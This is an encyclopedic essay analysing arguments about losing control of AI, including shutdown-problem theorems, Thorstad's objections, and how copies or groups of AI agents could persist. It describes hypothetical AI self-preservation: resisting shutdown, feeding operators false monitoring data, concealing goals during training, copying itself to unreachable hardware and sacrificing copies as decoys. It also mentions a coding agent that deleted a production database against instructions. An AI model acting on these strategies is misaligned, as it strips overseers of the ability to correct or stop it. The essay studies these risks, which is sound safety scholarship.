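# Distributed Agency and Shutdown Resistance in Arguments About Losing Control of AI

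## Why AI risk arguments ask whether a system can be switched off

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains one or more AI systems, and serious harm could follow. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research point out. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for an AI "kill switch".

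A simple objection to the argument that people could lose control of AI is that an AI system runs on a computer, and the computer's owner can turn it off. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article for general readers, likens this idea to the oldest advice in technical support, and Dahlgren, in *Just switch it off*, calls it the obvious objection. It is a good objection because it holds for nearly every program that has ever gone wrong. If it also holds for advanced AI, most catastrophe scenarios end when somebody notices the problem.

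An argument for loss of control has to explain why people couldn't or wouldn't switch the system off. The explanations are resistance (the system prevents people from stopping it), distribution (it runs in too many places for anyone to reach them all) and dependence (people could stop it but don't, because they rely on it too much). Each explanation means something different depending on what exactly would have to be switched off.

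### Weights, instances and agents

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The weights are stored in a file, which people can copy like any other. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and sends it an input. Each running copy is called an instance. Thousands of instances with the same weights can run at once, in several data centres and for unrelated customers.

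A bare model takes in text or images and returns an output. To build the products sold as AI agents, developers wrap the model in a second program. That program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It then carries out the action the model's output calls for, feeds the result back in, and repeats this until the task ends. The agent may also hold passwords, a budget and notes from earlier sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the important difference from earlier generative models as agents' ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

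Theorists use the word "agent" more strictly, for a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach its goals, based on its beliefs. A product sold as an AI agent may fit that description only while it is doing a task. People who ask whether a group of AI systems or a market is an agent mean the word in this strict sense.

"Shutdown" covers several acts that people tend to treat as one. An operator can stop one instance. A developer can withdraw a model from service, which stops all the instances on the developer's own machines. Someone can delete the weights, which is what Dahlgren means by switching off, or cut the electricity, which *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) presents as the last in a series of escalating measures.

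Colgan and colleagues give an example that shows how these acts differ. A leading developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in somebody else's data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. The developer could stop every instance on its own servers and delete its own copy of the weights, but the agent would keep running.

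### Resistance, distribution and dependence

The argument that an AI system would resist shutdown starts from the premise that a system with goals has a reason to stay in operation, since it can't reach them once it is off. This is one application of instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for very different goals. In the accounts given by Dahlgren and by Colgan and colleagues, most of the resistance happens before anyone has decided to shut the system down. Dahlgren argues that users first have to realise the model is dangerous, and that a model that stands to lose from their finding out may behave well throughout training. Colgan and colleagues describe a similar problem in an emergency, where a capable system could feed its operators false monitoring data, or deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

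That makes the reply hard to refute by pointing to an off switch, but it also makes the reply depend heavily on its premise. A system that has no goals beyond its current task, and is only persistent in finishing it, gives much weaker support to the idea of long concealment, though it might still obstruct a shutdown that interrupts its work.

The argument from distribution does not depend on such a premise. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a forum post, compares AI to computer worms and viruses. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988 and ILOVEYOU brought down email systems in 2000, and unplugging machines did little because the software was already copying itself elsewhere. The post adds that AI models are also just files, and once someone shares them, others can store them in countless places.

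The comparison with a worm is right about copying, but it overlooks how much harder a leading AI model is to run. A worm is a small program that works on ordinary computers, whereas a leading model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which someone has to buy, house and power. It is unclear how much this requirement makes a system easier to switch off, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. Part of the question is already settled for models whose developers publish the weights. Casper and Mindermann treat such a release as irreversible, and they report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

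The reply from dependence is that even if the switch works, someone has to decide to press it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, another forum post, asks who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall found that experts were also considering who would decide when to use an emergency stop. Colgan and colleagues suggest that a developer may hold back for commercial or legal reasons, or that the people involved may fail to agree in time that the system has crossed the threshold for shutdown. Over a longer period, people can come to rely on the system so much that stopping it would do obvious and immediate harm. This is one route to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work that people used to do.

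These obstacles can add up. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, the properties that make a system hard to unplug come in degrees, and any one of them is sufficient if it is strong enough. Evidence for the different obstacles is harder to combine. A laboratory test in which a model disables its own off switch is no evidence of whether a hospital would agree to run without its scheduling system, and a count of downloaded copies is no evidence of what any of those copies would do if someone tried to delete it.

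### A refusal and a weed

From the outside, resistance and mere persistence look alike. Somebody tried to stop the thing, and it is still there.

A person who refuses to leave a room is acting to stay, and they adapt to whatever is done to remove them. They will argue with someone who argues, hold on to the chair if someone pulls, and perhaps hide if they hear the police on the stairs. Bindweed is also hard to remove, because it grows back from any bit of root left in the soil, but nothing in it is acting to stay. It grows back in the same way whether the gardener used a fork or a spade, and it would have grown whether or not anyone wanted it gone.

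Shutdown resistance is behaviour by a system that works to prevent or delay its own shutdown, such as a model rewriting its shutdown script. Persistence means that a system continues to run despite attempts to stop it, whatever the cause. If thousands of people downloaded a model's weights before it was withdrawn and still run it, the model persists, and it would do so even if it had no goals. Resistance is one cause of persistence. Others are backups, automatic restarts and paying customers, and sometimes people resist a shutdown on a system's behalf.

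A rough test for resistance is to change the method of shutdown. If the behaviour changes to counter each new method, something is probably acting to keep the system running. Developers can try to prevent resistance by training the system differently or keeping the switch out of its reach. Neither helps with copies on other people's machines, because somebody has to find the hardware before shutting them down.

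Published usage is looser than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persistence among the capabilities that loss of control would require. Its examples are self-replication and cyberattacks on anyone trying to control the system, so the term refers to something a system does. The report defines each capability by a system's observable outputs and their effects, regardless of whether the system is conscious.

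### Four definitions of loss of control

Official and semi-official definitions differ on these points. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as scenarios in which "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

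Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily use the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code describes risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues found no definition of loss of control that they thought policymakers could act on, so they proposed three degrees of it. "Deviation" covers harm that is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is "difficult, but possible, to contain". "Strict" loss of control is "maximally severe and permanent", with human extinction as the example.

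| Source | Does it assume a single system? | Does it require intent? | Does it count how long the loss lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Yes, "an" AI | No, though the AI must be autonomous | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, "one or more" | Not in the definition, but a harmful propensity is a condition | Indirectly, by the cost of regaining control |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | One model, in all its versions | No | No |
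| Stix and colleagues | Mostly, in describing the categories | No, a malfunction is enough | Yes, as one of two axes |

Under the Code's glossary, "a model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, so a fine-tuned variant and the widely used original count together. The term still refers to one developer's model. A loss of control that arises between several companies' models has no obvious place in the Code's definition, even though the Code lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "one or more", which allows for several systems but leaves open whether they have to act together.

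The word "unintended" in RAND's definition refers to what humans meant to happen and leaves open what, if anything, the system was trying to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to requiring something like a motive. It names three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The propensity can come from a person who built or instructed the system to undermine control, so the system need not have formed the aim by itself. Stix and colleagues allow for "pure malfunctions", which they expect could still occur if researchers solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

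Two of the four sources also set dependence aside. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts the report's discussion to "active" loss of control, excluding the "passive" kind, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because its nature is uncertain. Both sources cover systems that evade their operators in much more detail than operators who depend on a system too heavily to stop using it.

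Nobody measures the duration of a loss of control in days or years. The Code mentions irreversibility only as a contributing feature of systemic risks, and its definition of loss of control, read literally, would cover very short episodes. Stix and colleagues test the definition on a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The user had plainly failed to "reliably direct" the agent, yet stopping it was easy. They conclude that the drafters can't have meant cases like this, since the Code also requires a significant impact on the EU market. That seems right, but it means that the market requirement excludes the trivial cases, not the definition of control.

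The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues complained that this left it unclear whether a case where recovery was possible but very costly counted as loss of control. The 2026 wording includes such cases. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) presents a scheme for handling these incidents that first separates "extremely costly" recovery from "impossible" recovery, because if recovery is impossible, the useful work has to happen beforehand.

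Stix and colleagues are the only ones to give lasting harm a separate axis, which they call "persistence". It measures how hard the harm is to interrupt, which is broader than whether the system keeps running. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to plot. Eight were Bounded and four Strict. The plot is of little use for judging duration, though, because they used estimated economic damage for both severity and persistence and gave each scenario the same figure on both axes. As a result, the plot can't distinguish a brief disaster from a mild but permanent loss.

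Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most definitions concern losing control of the AI and never establish what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a city's food supply depends on an AI system, switching the system off may restore people's control over it but make them lose control over whether they eat.

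These disagreements have led to four views of distributed agency and shutdown. The first is that the danger comes from a single agent that resists shutdown and copies itself to places its developers can't reach. The second is that a group of AI agents can itself become an agent, with goals that no single member has. The third is that control can be lost without any agent causing it, because competition and reliance on AI lead to the same outcome whichever systems take part. The fourth is the reverse of the worry about distribution, that spreading AI across many systems keeps it controllable.

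## The view that the danger is a single agent that resists shutdown and copies itself

This view concerns one AI system that has a goal, knows that people could turn it off, and is able to interfere when they try. Most software doesn't meet all three conditions. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, but it doesn't know about an off switch and can't interfere with one, so people alone decide whether it runs. An agent with a web browser, a way to run code and a channel for messaging people could disable its off switch, make threats or copy itself to new servers, so whether it stops would depend partly on what it wants. Thornley's argument still holds if "knows" and "wants" only describe how the system behaves.

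### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, and in 2012 Nick Bostrom stated the thesis of instrumental convergence in the form that most later writers use. The thesis is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, are useful for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in 2019, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

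This argument does not require a survival instinct. The coffee robot can have a reason to keep running even if it is indifferent to its own existence. So the objection that engineers would never program a machine to fear death does not refute the argument.

Nate Soares and colleagues turned the worry into a design problem in 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley works on a narrower problem, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because an object that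 does nothing would meet the other two.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley considers an agent at a moment when it can do one of three things. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem then assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
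- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
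- When it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

If an agent meets all six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

For example, suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutdown at 0. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance of shutdown, and if it interferes, the chance is 10%. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and interfering has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent interferes. It would do the same if it valued running only 0.1 more than shutdown, because interfering carries no penalty in this setting.

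The theorem therefore leaves open whether useful agents would have a preference about the button at all, and whether they would give anything up to act on it. Thornley has a further theorem for each question.

An agent that discriminates finely enough to be useful can hardly avoid caring when it stops. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers finding more to finding fewer. It could have a short run or a long one and find between zero and five facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two prospects (a condition called completeness), it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs, so it will favour either the shorter or the longer run in at least 30.

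How much an agent would give up to prevent shutdown depends on how patient it is. An agent that would give up 50 facts now for 101 facts in the next period is only modestly patient, yet on Thornley's assumptions it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would not be very useful.

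The natural response is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, so that the assumption that it doesn't care no longer holds. Thornley worries that this dislike might not be general enough or strong enough. An agent trained not to block the button could still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or create versions of itself that don't respond to the button. As for strength, suppose the agent in the example loses 6 points for tampering. Tampering is then worth 9 − 6 = 3, less than the 5 from leaving the button alone, so the agent leaves it alone. But the gain from tampering, before the penalty, is always 0.4 times the value of running, so the agent will tamper once it finds an opportunity that makes running worth more than 15. Developers would have tested it only on the opportunities that came up in training.

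### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the theorem but disputes how much it shows about catastrophe. Thorstad argues that answering the off-switch objection requires showing that agents would resist shutdown after people have asked them to stop, and in situations where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, not just that they sometimes avoid it. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what intelligent life from Earth could become. Thorstad holds that neither the informal argument, the formal arguments, nor the experiments in which models resist shutdown show this.

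Thorstad objects to the informal argument on the grounds that an agent may have several goals. Staying on helps an agent fetch coffee, but if it also cares about respecting people's wishes, resisting people who want to turn it off sets that goal back. Survival can therefore serve one goal without serving the agent's goals as a whole. Anyone who claims that it serves them all together has to say what the goals are and how much each one matters to the agent.

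This is correct, and the example with the 6-point penalty shows how much the outcome depends on the weights, but it doesn't favour either side by itself. Defenders of the view can say that nobody knows how to read the weights off a trained model, so nobody can promise that the right goal will outweigh the others when the stakes are high. Thorstad can answer that not knowing the weights isn't evidence that they are bad.

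The argument is even harder to make if it has to end in catastrophe, because a catastrophe would defeat most goals that involve people. An agent that wants to run a good hospital, for example, needs patients. To get from "agents avoid shutdown" to "agents avoid shutdown while destroying humanity", one has to assume that the agent places no value on human welfare or values something else more. Holders of the view often do assume this, and their standard example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Thorstad objects that the argument depends mostly on this assumption, but that its proponents devote little of their defence to it.

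The complaint is fair when applied to arguments about extinction, but it has less force against claims about loss of control in general, since three of the four official and semi-official definitions of that term cover harms well short of extinction. An agent that resisted shutdown to finish a fraud would count under several of those definitions, and the fraud wouldn't get in the way of its goals.

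Thorstad's most interesting objection is that Thornley's theorem considers only the preferences an agent has before anyone has asked it for anything. Preferences can be conditional on a request. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he prefers eating it to not eating it, but given that someone has told him to drop it, he prefers to drop it, and does. If the setup includes a stage at which a human can request shutdown, the agent learns something from the request, because people usually have a reason for making one. An agent that cares about people's wishes is also no longer indifferent to tampering, since tampering after a request is disobedience.

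Suppose the agent learns from the request and now believes there is a 20% chance that carrying on will end in a disaster it values at −100. Running is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Leaving the button alone is worth −6, interfering is worth −10.8, and shutting down at once is worth 0, so the agent shuts down. All the conditions of the theorem still hold. With these values, the agent shuts down after any request that raises its estimate of the chance of disaster above one in eleven.

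But the −100 has to be the agent's own valuation. The paperclip maker doesn't count a disaster for humans as a disaster, so it learns from the request only that somebody is about to reach for the button. Thorstad accepts that a defender could reply in this way, but says the defender would then have to argue that agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thorstad says an agent that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after emphatic warnings. The dog doesn't always obey either, "but he will not eat me", though people have had a very long time to learn that about dogs.

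In Thorstad's version, the request comes before the agent has had a chance to touch the button. If no request has come, the agent's unconditional preferences still apply, and according to the theorem it disables the button. So an agent could be willing to obey a request but have already disabled the button before one came. Whether it would do this depends on why it obeys. An agent that treats requests as useful warnings has a reason to keep the arrangement working, while one that merely dislikes disobeying has a reason to prevent the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops the more hopeful possibility. It models shutdown as a game in which the AI is there to assist a human, and adds deferring to the human as an option alongside blocking the shutdown and causing it.

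### Arguments from counting goals

Other arguments are meant to show that most goals lead to shutdown avoidance, without specifying which goals an agent has. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, gives an argument of this kind whose central step is simple. An agent trained by reward meets a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down permanently or move to a state that it can return to repeatedly. Suppose its rewards make shutting down the best choice. If the rewards for shutdown and the repeatable state are swapped, the agent can collect the larger reward many times by staying on, so staying on becomes the best choice as long as the agent doesn't discount the future much. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. With nine repeatable states,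 there are nine such counterparts, so at least nine in ten of the possible reward sets favour staying on.

This count gives a probability only if we assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward sets that fit its training. Thorstad rejects that assumption. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino ones, and large models also apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly. If training included anything resembling a shutdown request, the twins are not equally likely.

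*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues that Krakovna and Kramar build on. The paper argues that we can infer little about what a particular agent will do from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values. It also objects that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat, and that Turner and colleagues argue that agents would tend to avoid shutdown when they needed to show that agents would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe.

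These criticisms seem to succeed. A count of possible goals is informative only if training selects among them more or less at random, and developers work hard to ensure that it doesn't. Thornley's theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it is about what an agent will do if it has certain preferences, not about how common those preferences are.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

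Thornley's own reply to the problem is to give up completeness, the condition that the agent can rank any two prospects. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If two runs both end on Tuesday, the agent prefers the one with more paperclips, or more money for its user. If one ends on Tuesday and the other on Friday, it has no preference, however good or bad either is.

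People have preferences of roughly this shape, though it may sound incoherent. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single number cannot reproduce that pattern. To train an agent to have preferences like these, developers would give it lower reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and keep it from seeing which lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random.

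Thornley argues that the agent wouldn't also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because in practice no action determines how long a run will be. Each action only makes some lengths more likely than others. Imagine a shop that picks your free ice cream by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to rig the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference about length won't give up anything to shift the odds of shutdown.

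In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it, and resisting costs it one paperclip.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column, so it resists shutdown. The agent Thornley proposes has an equally misaligned goal, but it compares the two actions separately within each length. It allows shutdown because doing so is better by one paperclip both times.

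Thornley discusses exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient site, which is a reason to have several off switches. It might also build a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf in case things turn out well. Thornley expects the agent to avoid most such arrangements because they use resources, and to make no effort to hide the rest.

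The larger difficulty is that the agent may give up a lot of expected money. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can work, which earns $1 and leaves a 99% chance of going on to earn another $100, or steal, which brings in $2 and leaves a 1% chance of the same $100. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The agent still steals, because it only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, and in each of those comparisons stealing brings in a dollar more. Thornley answers that such an agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

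Thorstad calls this sort of loss a safety tax and thinks it is high. Thorstad's example comes from experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs almost perfectly and to collect nearly all the coins available in the length of each run. In Thorstad's version, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that extends it. A standard agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained with Thornley's method presses it about half the time, even if a hundred coins are added that can be reached only in the longer game.

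Thorstad compares this agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Thornley anticipated this kind of comparison. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and be in jail. The agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. That is a good answer to a charge of irrationality, but it does not help the user who wanted the coins.

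How much the tax matters depends on what the agent is for. The agent could have collected the lost coins only by extending its own run, and many operators would rather decide for themselves whether to extend it. The theft is more worrying because the agent ignores a consequence the user would certainly care about. Retraining can fix each such case once someone notices it. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about that.

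### Copies as a way of staying on

On this view, a single agent can use distribution to make the off switch matter less, so that it doesn't need to fight over the switch. The agent in the earlier example values running at 10 and faces a 50% chance of shutdown. Suppose it can make copies, each with an independent 50% chance of shutdown, and its goal succeeds if any of them survives. With two copies, its expected value rises from 5 to 7.5. With four, it is about 9.4, which is more than the 9 it could get by interfering with the button, and none of the four has to resist shutdown.

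The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the copies' chances are independent, which is false for copies on the developer's own servers because one decision can stop them all. Four copies that succeed or fail together are worth 5, the same as one copy. An agent following this logic would therefore gain little from more copies in the same place and a lot from one copy somewhere else. The second assumption is that the agent is satisfied when a copy of it succeeds.

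Writers on the shutdown problem have generally tried to deal with copies by including them in the definition of shutdown. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, counts a system as shut down only when the system and any subagents have stopped, and separates the agent's decision to obey from whether shutdown happens. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, says that an AI told to stop should presumably shut down its tools and "children" too, but sets the point aside as incidental. These definitions describe a successful shutdown but don't help anyone achieve one. Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

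Thornley is not very worried about copies, because a perfect copy of an agent with no preference about how long it runs would also have no such preference and would let people shut it down. To make a copy that resists, the agent would have to change the copy's weights without damaging its abilities. That probably means training the copy, which would give the agent its own alignment problem. But copies that don't resist shutdown may still keep running. An agent that wants paperclips may make a thousand copies because they get more work done, and although each would stop if told to, someone would have to find it and tell it.

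### When copies count as one agent

The example above stipulates that the copies are one agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask what would make them one. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI system speed up the home internet connection. The system launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. The original and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and the other companies' models might belong to the same agent or to none.

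The simplest answer is to treat everything running on the same weights as one system. This rule is easy to apply and useful to a developer who wants to withdraw a model, but it is a poor guide to what the copies are trying to do. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI agent's goals to its training data, two kinds of further training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. Only the effects of training are in the weights, so two identical copies can have opposed aims if one is negotiating for the buyer of a house and the other for the seller.

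Their own proposal is to count agents by their goals. They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them, no matter which, gets what she wants. Then Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did and give Betty her savings before the court can take them. To deter either twin, the law has to treat the pair as one agent and punish both.

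The same difference determines how copies react to shutdown. One copy might want the task done, while another wants *my* task done, meaning that it has to do the task itself. Copies that share the sentence "I want my task done" word for word can still want different things, as two people do when they both say "I want to live." Suppose copies A and B are working on the same task, either could finish it alone, and copy A values success at 10.

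| What the operator stops | Value to A if it wants "the task done" | Value to A if it wants "my task done" |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 10 | 0 |
| Only B | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If an agent wants only to get a task done, and a copy of it can do the task, it has no reason to resist being shut down. An operator can stop it easily and conclude that the model is safe to shut down, even though the test never threatened its goal. The agent would resist only if the operator tried to shut down the last copy, or all of them at once. It also has good reason to make copies and to sacrifice some of them as decoys.

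If A wants to complete its task itself, it has a reason to resist shutdown even when an identical copy is ready to take over. But it has no reason to protect another copy, B, and it gains nothing by copying itself to escape, since the copy's success wouldn't be its own. Operators would face many small, uncoordinated acts of resistance, unless the copies found it useful to bargain with one another.

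The danger in this view, one agent that survives by spreading, therefore requires both a wish to stay on and a goal that doesn't refer to the instance that has it. None of the theorems about shutdown shows that an agent would have such a goal, because what counts as the agent is assumed in all of them. It is also unclear which kind of goal training tends to produce. A model trained to finish whatever its user has asked might learn either kind, since the instance that got the request in training was normally the one that carried it out.

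The distinction already matters for company policy. Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of the safety risks when models try to avoid shutdown. This commitment might reduce resistance from a system whose goals belong to the model as a whole, but not from an instance whose goal is to finish its current task.

A shared task is a better test than shared weights of whether copies of an AI form a single agent, but it is hard to apply from outside, because goals can't be observed directly and copies with something to hide may misreport theirs. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its acts would have legal force only with a digital certificate unique to that corporation.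 The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power for their goals, so they would be careful to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Corporations that chose badly would lose their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents.

The proposal uses instrumental convergence in a new way. If nearly every goal requires resources, a court that can take away computing power has leverage over nearly every agent, whatever its goals. But that leverage extends only to the corporation's property. A copy running on stolen or hidden hardware holds nothing that a court could seize, and dissolving the corporation would not turn it off. An A-corp could also include more than copies of one AI, since it could employ AIs with different weights, and some of its lower-level workers might not share its goals at all.

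## The view that a group of AI agents can become an agent itself

The second view is that AI agents could form a group with beliefs and goals of its own without a law to create it, even if they came from different developers and had different tasks. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would require new legislation.

The idea comes from philosophy, where the usual examples are firms, courts and states. Its best-known defence is *Group Agency* (2011), a book by Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and acts on those goals in light of its representations. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes to get it. A group is an agent if, as a whole, it has representations and goals and acts on them in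 this way.

To count as having a goal, a group must keep pursuing it as circumstances change, not just act once in a way that looks purposeful. If a firm's goal is to make money, we should expect it to raise prices when demand grows, look for a new supplier when the old one fails, and close a factory that keeps losing money. Different employees will do these things, and some may dislike the decisions they carry out.

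A lot of cooperation falls short of group agency. When workers go on strike or villagers build something together, they coordinate and may even share an intention, but List still attributes the agency to the individuals. AI agents therefore don't become a group agent just by exchanging messages and dividing up a job. Disagreement among members doesn't rule out group agency, provided we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behavior.

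### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit show why a group's beliefs can't just be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three AI agents handle purchasing for a company. They all accept that the company should buy from a supplier if, and only if, the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
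| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma.

The answers to the first two questions settle the third, so the group can be consistent in only four ways. If it buys, it overrules B and C, who oppose buying. If it declines because the price is unfair, it overrules A and C, who think the price is fair. If it declines because the supplier is unreliable, it overrules A and B, who think the supplier is reliable. If it declines for both reasons, it overrules both of those majorities. So a consistent group has to hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

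One solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case the company buys. But this method can produce a decision that every member opposes. Suppose there is a third requirement, that the supplier can deliver by Friday, and that A doubts only the delivery date, B only the price and C only the reliability. All three agents then think the company shouldn't buy, but each requirement passes by two votes to one, so it does.

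Someone who asked each agent whether to buy would predict the wrong result. A correct prediction requires knowing the agents' views on the premises and how the group combines them. List and Pettit accept that the group's attitudes can't change unless something in the members' contributions changes. They deny only that the group's view on a question is a simple function of the members' views on that same question.

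The dilemma is also a reason to doubt that groups often become agents by accident. A group that votes issue by issue is liable to contradict itself, and List and Pettit argue that other equally simple methods have the same problem. To become an agent, a group needs some arrangement that keeps its views consistent, and members can manipulate such an arrangement. Agent B, who opposes the purchase, can prevent it by falsely reporting that the supplier is unreliable. B's strategy is then the best explanation of what the group does. Agents that share a goal and differ only in what they have seen have no reason to mislead each other like this, so groups of AI agents might be steadier than committees of people.

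### Corporations and AI

List argues that corporations and AI systems are alike in an important way because both can be agents without being human. He describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social hardware. This view relies on functionalism, the position that something is a belief or a goal because of what it does in the system, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, agency can exist in a brain, a computer or an organisation. A corporation staffed by AI agents would combine the last two, and it is hard to see why that would be impossible if each is possible separately.

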